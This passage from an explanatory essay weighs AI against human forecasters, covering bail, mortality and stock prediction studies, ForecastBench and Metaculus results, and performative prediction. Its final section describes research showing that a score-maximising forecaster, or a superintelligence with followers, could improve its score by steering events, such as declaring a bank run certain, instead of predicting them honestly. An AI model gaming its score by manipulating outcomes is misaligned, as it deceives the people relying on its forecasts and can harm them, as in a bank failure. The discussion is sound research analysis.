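Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In the best-known study of these decisions, published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors analyzed more than 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. At the time, the law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers' program predicted that risk from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

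Comparing the program with the judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around this by relying on differences in strictness between judges, who are assigned cases more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and had the program choose additional people to jail from that group until as many were jailed as under a strict judge.

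The program chose much better than the strict judges. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation of the whole system, using the program reduced missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed appearances. These larger figures are less certain because they require a guess about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

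There is good evidence that subtle patterns in the records don't explain this. A program that learned only to imitate the judges, using the written file, made better choices than they did. Whatever the judges added from the courtroom, such as an impression of the defendant's manner, seems to have been mostly noise. Sharad Goel, who led the 2010 study of sports markets, later showed with other colleagues that a short checklist based on age and past missed court dates, which a judge could work out on paper, does about as well as a complex program.

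Better predictions have also been hard to turn into better decisions. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied judges who could overrule a program's recommendations, and found that about 90% of them did worse than the program when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently had useful knowledge that the program lacked. In Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that requiring judges to consult a simple risk score changed releases only a little, and that they drifted back toward their old habits.

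### Danish lives as sequences of events

In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers had thousands of facts about each child but only about two thousand children to learn from. Life2vec, published in December 2023 by Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues, drew on Danish government registers with dated records of the diagnoses, jobs, incomes and addresses of about six million people.

The researchers treated each event as a word and each life as a text, and trained a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots to fill in missing events. They then trained it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 2015. The network beat the next-best method by about 11% on their measure of accuracy. The other methods included simpler neural networks and life tables, which use little more than age and sex.

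The 78% accuracy highlighted in news reports comes from a test group in which about half the people had died. If only 1.5% of people this age die within four years, and the program is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who live, then out of 100,000 people it would correctly flag 1,170 who die and wrongly flag 21,670 who live. Only about one in twenty of the people it flagged would die. That is over three times the average risk, which could be valuable to a health service, but the program would not reliably identify who will die.

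Having millions of cases helped, but much of the uncertainty remained, so the result does not overturn the findings that individual lives are hard to predict. Deaths are also easier to predict than many outcomes, because people are often ill for years beforehand.

Outsiders could not easily check life2vec on other people, since Denmark does not let the data leave its secure systems. A related model, Delphi-2M, has since passed a stricter test. Researchers trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain and published results for over a thousand diseases in 2025. They also applied it unchanged to 1.9 million Danes. It was less accurate there but still worked, so it had learned more than patterns specific to British records.

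### Share prices

The best-documented market case is a 2020 study by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, which tested how well different methods predicted the next month's returns on nearly 30,000 American shares over 60 years. The study used 94 facts about each company, as well as data on the economy.

Their best neural networks explained 0.40% of the variance, compared with 0.16% for a simple formula that used a company's size, its book value relative to its price, and its recent returns. Explaining 0.40% of the variance reduces the typical error by only 0.2%, since √(1 − 0.004) = 0.998, which is almost no improvement by the standard of the sports study. Yet in simulated trading, buying the shares that a network rated highest and betting against those it rated lowest earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as a leading older strategy. This is possible because a trader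 can use a small advantage on thousands of shares every month, so the luck mostly averages out.

The networks relied mainly on signals that investors already knew about, such as recent price trends and how easily a share trades. The new part was how these signals combine. For example, a price trend might mean something different for a small company than for a large one. There are far too many such combinations for a person to test.

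Much of the profit on paper would be hard to collect. Doron Avramov and colleagues found in 2023 that it shrinks considerably without the smallest and most troubled companies, and that the strategies trade so often that trading costs reduce what is left. Patterns also fade after people learn about them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found that returns on 97 published signals were 58% lower after publication. Returns were already 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, which is the most that flukes in that data could explain. The further drop after publication suggests that investors traded on the research.

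Tests of language models on old market data have another weakness. A model trained on text from 2024 may have memorized what happened to prices in 2022. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed in 2025 that such models can recall past stock-index levels and economic figures, so an accurate "forecast" for a period covered by their training data may come from memory.

There is at least one long record with real money. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, its Medallion fund earned about 39% a year after fees from 1988 to 2018 by trading on patterns in prices, some of which its own staff could not explain. Nobody outside can check what the patterns were. (AI traders on prediction markets have much shorter records.)

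### What made the successes possible

All five cases offered many similar examples with known outcomes.

| Prediction | Examples to learn from | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane's path and strength | Nearly 5,000 storms, plus global weather data | Hours to days |
| Sex from an eye photograph | 284,335 patients | None |
| Missed court dates | Over 750,000 decisions | Weeks or months |
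| Deaths in Denmark | Registers covering about six million people | Up to four years |
| Share returns | Nearly 30,000 shares over 60 years | One month |

Slow feedback is mostly a handicap for people, because a program can learn from old records whose outcomes are already known. A bail judge may never hear whether a defendant came back to court, which helps explain why a checklist could do better. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but a program still predicted storm paths more accurately than they did. Fast feedback evidently isn't enough for experts to keep up when the useful information is spread across more data than they can take in.

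The gains from hidden signals seem large for hurricanes and small for heart attacks. For bail, most of the gain came from using two or three obvious facts consistently. That consistency is probably the part of a machine's advantage that would carry over most easily to politics, but it is also the part that superforecasters have come closest to matching.

### Coups, treaties and other rare events

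There have been roughly 500 coup attempts since 1950, in very different countries and decades. A major peace treaty may have only a handful of close precedents. Many people conclude that no amount of intelligence can find a subtle pattern in so few cases, because too many false patterns appear by chance.

Suppose 5% of unstable governments face a coup attempt in a given year, and a forecaster suspects that some warning sign doubles the risk. If the sign has appeared 20 times, she would expect one attempt if the sign is irrelevant and two if it doubles the risk. But even if the sign is irrelevant, there would be two or more attempts 26% of the time, so two attempts would be weak evidence for her theory. With 20,000 cases, she would expect either 1,000 or 2,000 attempts and could easily tell which theory was right. A program that checks thousands of possible signs against a few hundred coups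 will find many that match past coups only by chance and don't help predict new ones.

Several political scientists reported that complex machine learning predicted civil wars much better than older statistical formulas. Kapoor and Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, re-examined this work and found that information about the outcomes had leaked into the tests. In one case, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried hints about which cases were wars. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex methods did no better than decades-old formulas. The pair found similar leaks in 17 fields of science.

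Optimists answer that a general model can also learn about coups from other kinds of events. Officers deciding whether to join a coup have to guess what their peers will do, as do depositors in a bank run and workers in a wildcat strike. A model trained on accounts of all three might recognize the same dynamic in a barracks even with little information about it.

Hurricanes offer some support for this. Five thousand storms is not much data for a neural network, but DeepMind's model also learned from ordinary weather all over the world. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, told AFP (via eNCA) that it is the same model the company uses for everyday weather, pushed to its limits.

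Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because by definition the training data contain nothing as extreme for that place and month. An earlier study found that AI models underestimated such records, with larger errors for more extreme records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that even a perfect forecaster would underestimate records if she gave only the average of the possible outcomes. If she forecasts 38°C and the outcome is usually within two degrees, chance will occasionally push the temperature to 42°C, and anyone who looks only at those days will find her forecasts too low.

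Researchers scored probabilities on all days, whether or not a record fell. Four AI models forecast record heat and cold in 2022 better than the leading physics-based system at almost every lead time from two to ten days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reached the same conclusion about heat. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. Some of the improvement came from fewer false alarms rather than from anticipating the records.

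*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A good average can therefore hide failures on the cases people most want to know about, although DeepMind's newer model seems much better at predicting changes of course.

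Weather is also a favorable case for transfer, because air obeys the same laws on a record-breaking day as on any other. Nobody knows whether coups, strikes and bank runs have enough in common for lessons from one to improve forecasts of another. Human experts already reason by analogy across such events, so to outperform them an AI would have to find better analogies or judge more accurately when an analogy fails.

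Researchers cannot test this on past coups, because a language model's training data includes their outcomes. They would have to compare forecasts of future coups from two equally capable models, one trained on many kinds of events and the other mainly on politics. With only a few coup attempts in most years, it could take a decade to learn which model is more accurate.

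## What contests between AI and human forecasters show

Forecasting tournaments settle hundreds of questions a year about elections, wars, prices and company news, so they can show whether AI forecasts better than people much sooner than rare events such as coup attempts can. In mid-2025, the best AI systems were clearly worse at these questions than the best people. By mid-2026, the two were about equal. AI may be levelling off because little more accuracy is possible, or it may keep improving and overtake people. The contests so far are too small to distinguish between these possibilities, but they provide some evidence about where a large AI lead would have to come from.

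### ForecastBench

In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark, forecasters give probabilities for yes/no questions that nobody can answer yet. As Epoch AI notes, the answers therefore can't be in a model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions* from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. For market questions, forecasters also see the site's own probability from ten days before their forecasts are due.

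The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AIs answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market site's probability on the day forecasts are due. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had answers. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on these and the sites' probabilities scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.017. An AI with a better raw score can therefore rank below the superforecasters if its questions were easier for the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

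*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) put the superforecasters' lead over the best AIs at 0.017 Brier points. If the superforecasters had been as accurate as possible, this gap would mean that the AIs' probabilities were typically off by 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.017 is 0.13). The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in a year. At that rate, AI would catch up in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

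AI caught up a little sooner. It matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The closest was from the startup Cassi AI, with a p-value of 0.41. This means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

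A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The clearest sign that AI is overtaking human forecasters comes from dataset questions. By July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. But doing well on them depends on looking up many figures and working out how often they have changed in the past, which suits a computer, so a lead there may not carry over to one-off political events.

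### The human score from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI keeps improving while the human score dates from two years ago. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objections are reasonable.

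The small number of questions is probably a bigger problem than the age of the snapshot. On the 57 market questions, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.002 to 0.035. That is about 0.017 either way, as much as the gap between AI and humans in January. Testing AI on thousands more questions can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from how few questions the superforecasters answered.

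The superforecasters' score dates from 2024, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Superforecasters may be more accurate today because they can use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites an experiment in which 991 people became 24% to 28% more accurate with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. But the difficulty adjustment treats beating the market as no harder in 2026 than in 2024. Prediction markets have since attracted far more money and many AI traders. If this has made prices more accurate, the AIs' scores understate how well they forecast.

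A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets a single model against the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This is compatible with Good Judgment's complaint about teams, because the median of 39 people who don't talk to each other is harder to match than one superforecaster but probably easier to match than a good team. Matching that median therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams.

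AI also gets many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that, with enough evaluations, one AI would eventually pass the human mark by chance. The leaderboard had 273 entries by August. If fifty of them were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, the luckiest could easily rank above them. (In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.)

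The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026, but it does not seem to have published any results by early December.

### Market prices as a yardstick

Comparing forecasters with market prices avoids some of these problems, because every market question has a price. No entrant in *The Copier Line* demonstrably beat the market price, though the superforecasters came close with a lead of 0.017 over it, as did Cassi with a lead of 0.022.

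This test was harder than it sounds, because entrants saw a price from ten days before the deadline but the analysis compared them with the price on the deadline. Over about 3,200 questions, the later price scored 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. Against the earlier price, the superforecasters' lead would be roughly 0.025 and Cassi's 0.030. The later price is still a reasonable standard, though, because an AI that searches the web could have looked it up.

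If leads of 0.02 over the market are real, the market's avoidable error must be at least 0.02, which means its prices are typically at least 14 percentage points away from the best probability. That seems like a large error for a market. Luck may explain part of the lead, and some of the sites are easy to beat, such as Manifold, which uses play money.

Most entrants seem to add little to the market price. The institute runs its own simple models, which cannot search for news, both with and without the price. They do barely better than always forecasting 50% when they don't have the price, and much better when they do, but still worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. In Cassi's system, a language model reconsiders any forecast that differs a lot from the market's. In January, that step improved its score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half the gap between AI and the superforecasters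 at the time. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better, for example by giving a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s.

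That example is weak evidence. Moving from 92% to 100% on a correct forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and a forecast of 100% gets an infinitely bad log score if it is wrong. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight of these decisions a year, so the test can't have covered many. The AI only matched the market, which is more interesting, but an AI that copies prices will do that whether or not the market is close to the ceiling.

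Some earlier reports of AI beating people used *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against relying on these results because web searches can turn up articles from after the event. In one backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, an AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without it, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

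Another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers also tested it against the market on 64 live questions in August 2025. Using live questions avoids the problem with backtesting, but the developers said 64 were too few to show a difference.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, has fresher human forecasts. Each season, ten Pro Forecasters and many AI systems, called bots, answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the January to April 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The Pros answered 99 of those questions.

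The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides have access to the same news, but the bots can't see what the Pros have said. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, to avoid choosing bots that merely got lucky against the Pros. It then combines each group's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

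The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score, where zero means a tie. Metaculus does not give this score for the second half of 2025.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
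| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, such as 49% when the Pros gave it 60%. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less, such as 59.8% compared with 60%.

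The bots seemed to get worse over the first four seasons, but the intervals are so wide that the true gap might have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck. In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite the Pros' wins "by a large margin" because Metaculus did not publish the spring results until September.

The humans look stronger when forecasters are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The bots do relatively better as a team because combining their forecasts cancels some of their mistakes. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had already seen each other's forecasts, so combining theirs probably helped less. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score. In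 summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

In Metaculus's spring results, the bots were behind by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones, but ahead by 3.5 on questions with numeric answers, such as the average price of gasoline in April. These groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the pattern resembles the one on ForecastBench, where AI caught up first on questions about data.

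Newer models do not always forecast better. Metaculus runs 65 simple bots that differ mainly in the language model they use. In spring, the best bot used GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3 against the other simple bots. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 8.6, almost the same as o3, which scored 8.5 and which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Metaculus estimates that new models gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 7 points more than o3.

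This is consistent with a plateau but is not strong evidence of one, because each score has a margin of error of three or four points and Metaculus suggests that its standard prompt may suit some models better than others. In all eight comparisons between two versions of the same model, the version set to reason for longer still did better.

Scaffolds, the software that handles a model's searches and combines its forecasts, have also become more useful. In mid-2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Some of the bot team's recent improvement therefore came from better scaffolds, which might keep improving for a while even if the underlying models stopped.

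### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third.

In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588, and then by bots from two startups, Cassi and Mantic. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who now works with Preseen, still considers the Cups more like exhibitions than strict contests.

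With fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. In July, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th place.

The Cups show that AI gains some of its accuracy through thorough research. De Neufville says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's AI read election results in Amharic in files from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Anyone could have found these facts, but few people would have bothered for a single question. Such research brings a forecaster closer to the public-information ceiling, but it yields no further gains once the AI has read everything relevant.

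### Profits on prediction markets

Some companies report large trading profits, which may seem strange if AI is only about as accurate as the best people. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Preseen says it turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25% using a portfolio that balances bets on some shares with bets against others, so that general rises and falls in the market cancel out.

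Alexander thinks speed and coverage explain much of this. A person might spend several hours finding a mispriced market and several more working out the right price. She can then bet perhaps a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do the same for hundreds of markets every week.

Profit depends heavily on the number of bets. Suppose an AI makes 200 bets a week at even odds for 30 weeks. To turn $35 into $2 million, its money has to grow by an average of only 0.18% per bet. If it sized its bets by the Kelly rule, it could do that by winning about 53% of them. (This ignores fees and assumes that each bet is settled before the next.) An equally accurate forecaster who made one bet a week would turn $35 into $37 over the same period.

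So even if a story about huge profits is true, the bot's lead in accuracy could be very small. We also hear mostly from winners, since founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. This is better evidence of accuracy than profits are, because extra bets don't multiply the winnings in the tournament. It is only one tournament, but the result fits Alexander's guess in July that bots were very slightly better than the best humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

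### Why a tie fits both a ceiling and a crossing

The rough tie that Alexander described in November is consistent with AI either stopping at the level of the best humans or pulling ahead, because AI has to catch up with them first in both cases. The summer contest had a margin of error of about 6 points, so it would usually have shown a tie for any true gap between −6 and +6. An AI that gained 0.9 points a month would take about 13 months to cross that range, so we should expect two tied seasons in a row even if AI is improving as fast as ever.

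The bot team gained 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but only 1 point in the four months between spring and summer. This is too little evidence to conclude that progress slowed. At 0.9 points a month, the team would have gained about 3.6 points over those four months, and the margin of error for the change, about 7 points, is too large to distinguish a gain of 1 from a gain of 3.6.

A lasting lead on new questions would be the most direct evidence that AI had surpassed human forecasters. The smallest of Alexander's estimates for the best possible AI amounts to a lead of about 4 head-to-head points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead, Metaculus would need about 160 questions if scores varied as much as they did in spring. If they varied as much as they did in summer, it would need five times as many questions as the summer contest had. Bots can answer thousands of questions,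 so the Pros' time limits the size of these contests.

Even if the tie lasts for years, it won't prove there is a ceiling on accuracy, because the humans may be improving too. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros adopt every improvement, they could stay level with the bots while both become much more accurate.

One way around this is to compare new AIs with an old one that never changes, though the old model's knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus does something similar when it sets GPT-4o's score to zero. On one benchmark, models became about 21% less accurate on true/false questions over four years as their training data aged. New models would therefore seem to keep improving relative to an old one even if forecasting accuracy had stopped rising, unless the old model's news searches fully made up for what it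 didn't know.

Market prices have a similar problem. As more AIs trade, prices will reflect more of their information and analysis, so the market will be harder for each new AI to beat. A shrinking lead over the market might mean that AI has reached the ceiling, or only that the market has caught up with AI. A growing lead would be easier to interpret, as long as the AI forecast without seeing the price, because it would show that even a market full of AI traders was still making avoidable errors.

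AI could also level off on ordinary questions but keep improving on conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's November post, and it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, so it has room to improve on them.

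### What disagreement between forecasters reveals

If two forecasters have the same information and both are as accurate as that information allows, their probabilities match on every question. Disagreement between forecasters with the same information is therefore a sign of avoidable error, and we can calculate how much error without knowing the right probabilities.

Suppose two forecasters say A and B, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The Brier score of their average is

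((A + B)/2 − y)² = [(A − y)² + (B − y)²]/2 − (A − B)²/4.

The average of two forecasts always scores better than the average of their separate scores, by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If one forecaster says 60%, the other says 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, which averages 0.10. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Two forecasters who are tied over many questions but typically disagree by 20 percentage points could both improve their scores by 0.01 by averaging their forecasts.

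The head-to-head score on a question is zero when the Pros and the bots make the same forecast. We can infer from the published interval that spring scores were typically about 18 points from zero, as when one team gives the actual outcome 60% and the other gives it 50%. For log scores, the gain from averaging two forecasts is roughly an eighth of the squared difference in log probability, and 0.18²/8 is about 0.004. An average of the Pros' and bots' forecasts would therefore have scored about 0.4 head-to-head points higher than the average of the two teams' scores. For summer, the same calculation gives about 1.3 points if there were again around 100 questions.

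If the teams' errors were independent, a perfect forecaster with the same information would beat each team by about twice these margins, or 0.8 points in spring and 2.5 in summer. Both figures are well below Alexander's smallest estimate.

But the Pros' and the bots' errors are surely not independent. Both teams read much the same news, and language models learned to reason about it from human writing. The best forecasters on both sides underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, for example. Mistakes that both teams share don't show up as disagreement between their forecasts. A superintelligence could still beat both teams by a wide margin, but most of its lead would have to come from avoiding these shared mistakes, for instance by noticing patterns that both teams missed.

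Comparing AI systems with each other could show whether they are approaching a ceiling. If systems from different companies agreed more closely each year while their scores stopped improving, the simplest explanation would be that they had extracted most of the predictive value of public information. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers an early comparison, showing forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Alexander got forecasts of 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. Those forecasts are almost identical under the Brier score, but if the treaty happened, Preseen would win by 79 head-to-head points.

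Agreement between systems is informative only if they are independent, and many are not. Of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecasts. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports that bots that checked similar questions or prediction markets also tended to score higher, although the link was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Systems that share a model and look up the same prices will agree wherever the ceiling on accuracy is. A better test would use models from different developers, trained on data that overlap as little as possible, and withhold market prices until all of them had made their forecasts.

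## What changes when the forecaster acts on the world

In the contests between AI and people, the forecasts have hardly any effect on what happens. One tournament asked about deaths at sea, and the Chinese fisherman who killed a coast guard officer in 2011 had presumably never heard of it. A superintelligence would have more effect on events if governments and investors acted on its forecasts, or if it acted on them itself. Its influence could make some events easier to predict and others harder. It might also be able to get what it wanted without predicting much.

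### Correct forecasts that allow for their own effects

Some people don't bother to vote if they think an election is already decided. Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses a reform that ended this practice to estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a smaller drop of 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls while French polling stations were still open.

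The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make it impossible to publish accurate economic forecasts. A forecaster who allows for people's reaction has to change her forecast, people then react to the changed forecast, and so on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that there can be a way out. (Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.)

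The forecaster needs a number that is still right after people have reacted to it. Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect many others to, so that publishing a forecast of x% produces a turnout of

f(x) = 90 − x/2.

Suppose a forecaster's published prediction changes voter turnout, so that turnout is 90% minus half the forecast. If she publishes 70%, turnout is 55%. If she corrects the forecast to 55%, turnout is 62.5%, so she is wrong again. She can instead solve x = 90 − x/2 and publish the answer, 60%, which produces a turnout of 60%.

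A solution always exists if f has no sudden jumps. Turnout cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the forecast and turnout must be equal somewhere from 0% to 100%.

If the outcome changes abruptly in response to the published forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose the government runs an emergency campaign whenever the turnout forecast is below 60%, and turnout is 70% with the campaign and 50% without it. Any forecast below 60% leads to 70% turnout and any other forecast leads to 50%, so no forecast is correct. The forecaster could still be right on average by publishing 60% half the time and a number just below it the other half, since turnout would then average 60%.

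Finding the right number is harder than proving it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know f exactly, including how much people believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. A superintelligence could probably estimate people's reactions better than a human could, but for a one-off event it would get only one chance to test its estimate.

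### Several forecasts that would all come true

If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, as in the turnout example, only one forecast can be correct. There may be several when people do what they expect others to do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes a probability p, the real probability becomes

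f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The two are equal when p is 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the expected Brier score for each of these forecasts and for a forecast that a run is certain.

| Published forecast | Real probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The first three forecasts are all honest and correct, so the forecaster's choice among them determines how likely the bank is to fail. The Brier score gives her no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. If she cares only about this score, she will announce that a run is certain, because this makes the outcome more predictable. The log score penalizes false certainty more, but her best forecast under it is still about 97%.

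The Brier and log scores are proper, meaning that they reward honest forecasts when those forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper score guarantees honesty once forecasts do affect events. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points away from the truth. For yes/no questions, they can design scores that keep the forecaster as close to honest as they like if her influence is limited, but they prove that no score can do this when there are more than two outcomes.

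*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the new model changes the bank's lending again.

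Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between a *stable* model, which is the best one for the world it has helped to create, and an *optimal* model, which has the lowest error once its own influence is counted. Their toy example is a biased coin. Suppose it has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. A forecast of 70% then makes the real chance 74%, and repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is stable and matches the real chance. But the forecast with the best expected score is 83%, even though the real chance is then only 77%.

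Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the world and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved. They also prove that it can fail to settle if these conditions don't hold.

A later result shows that calibration means little in such cases. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always find well-calibrated forecasts, however people react to them. In one of the paper's examples, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The calibrated forecaster stays at about 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 0% does better, with an expected score of 0.01, because the event then has only a 1% chance of happening.

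Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, calls these two routes to a good score *learning* and *steering*. The accuracy ceiling limits only learning, because its formula, q(1 − q), assumes that the forecast does not affect q, the best available probability. A superintelligence with many followers could therefore score better than the ceiling for a forecaster who only observes, even if it were no better at predicting.

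It could do this without intending to. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an AI could fall into the pattern just by noticing that some forecaster's predictions always seem to come true. If it then adjusts its own account of the future until that forecaster's predictions and the events agree, it may settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### How strong the effect is in practice

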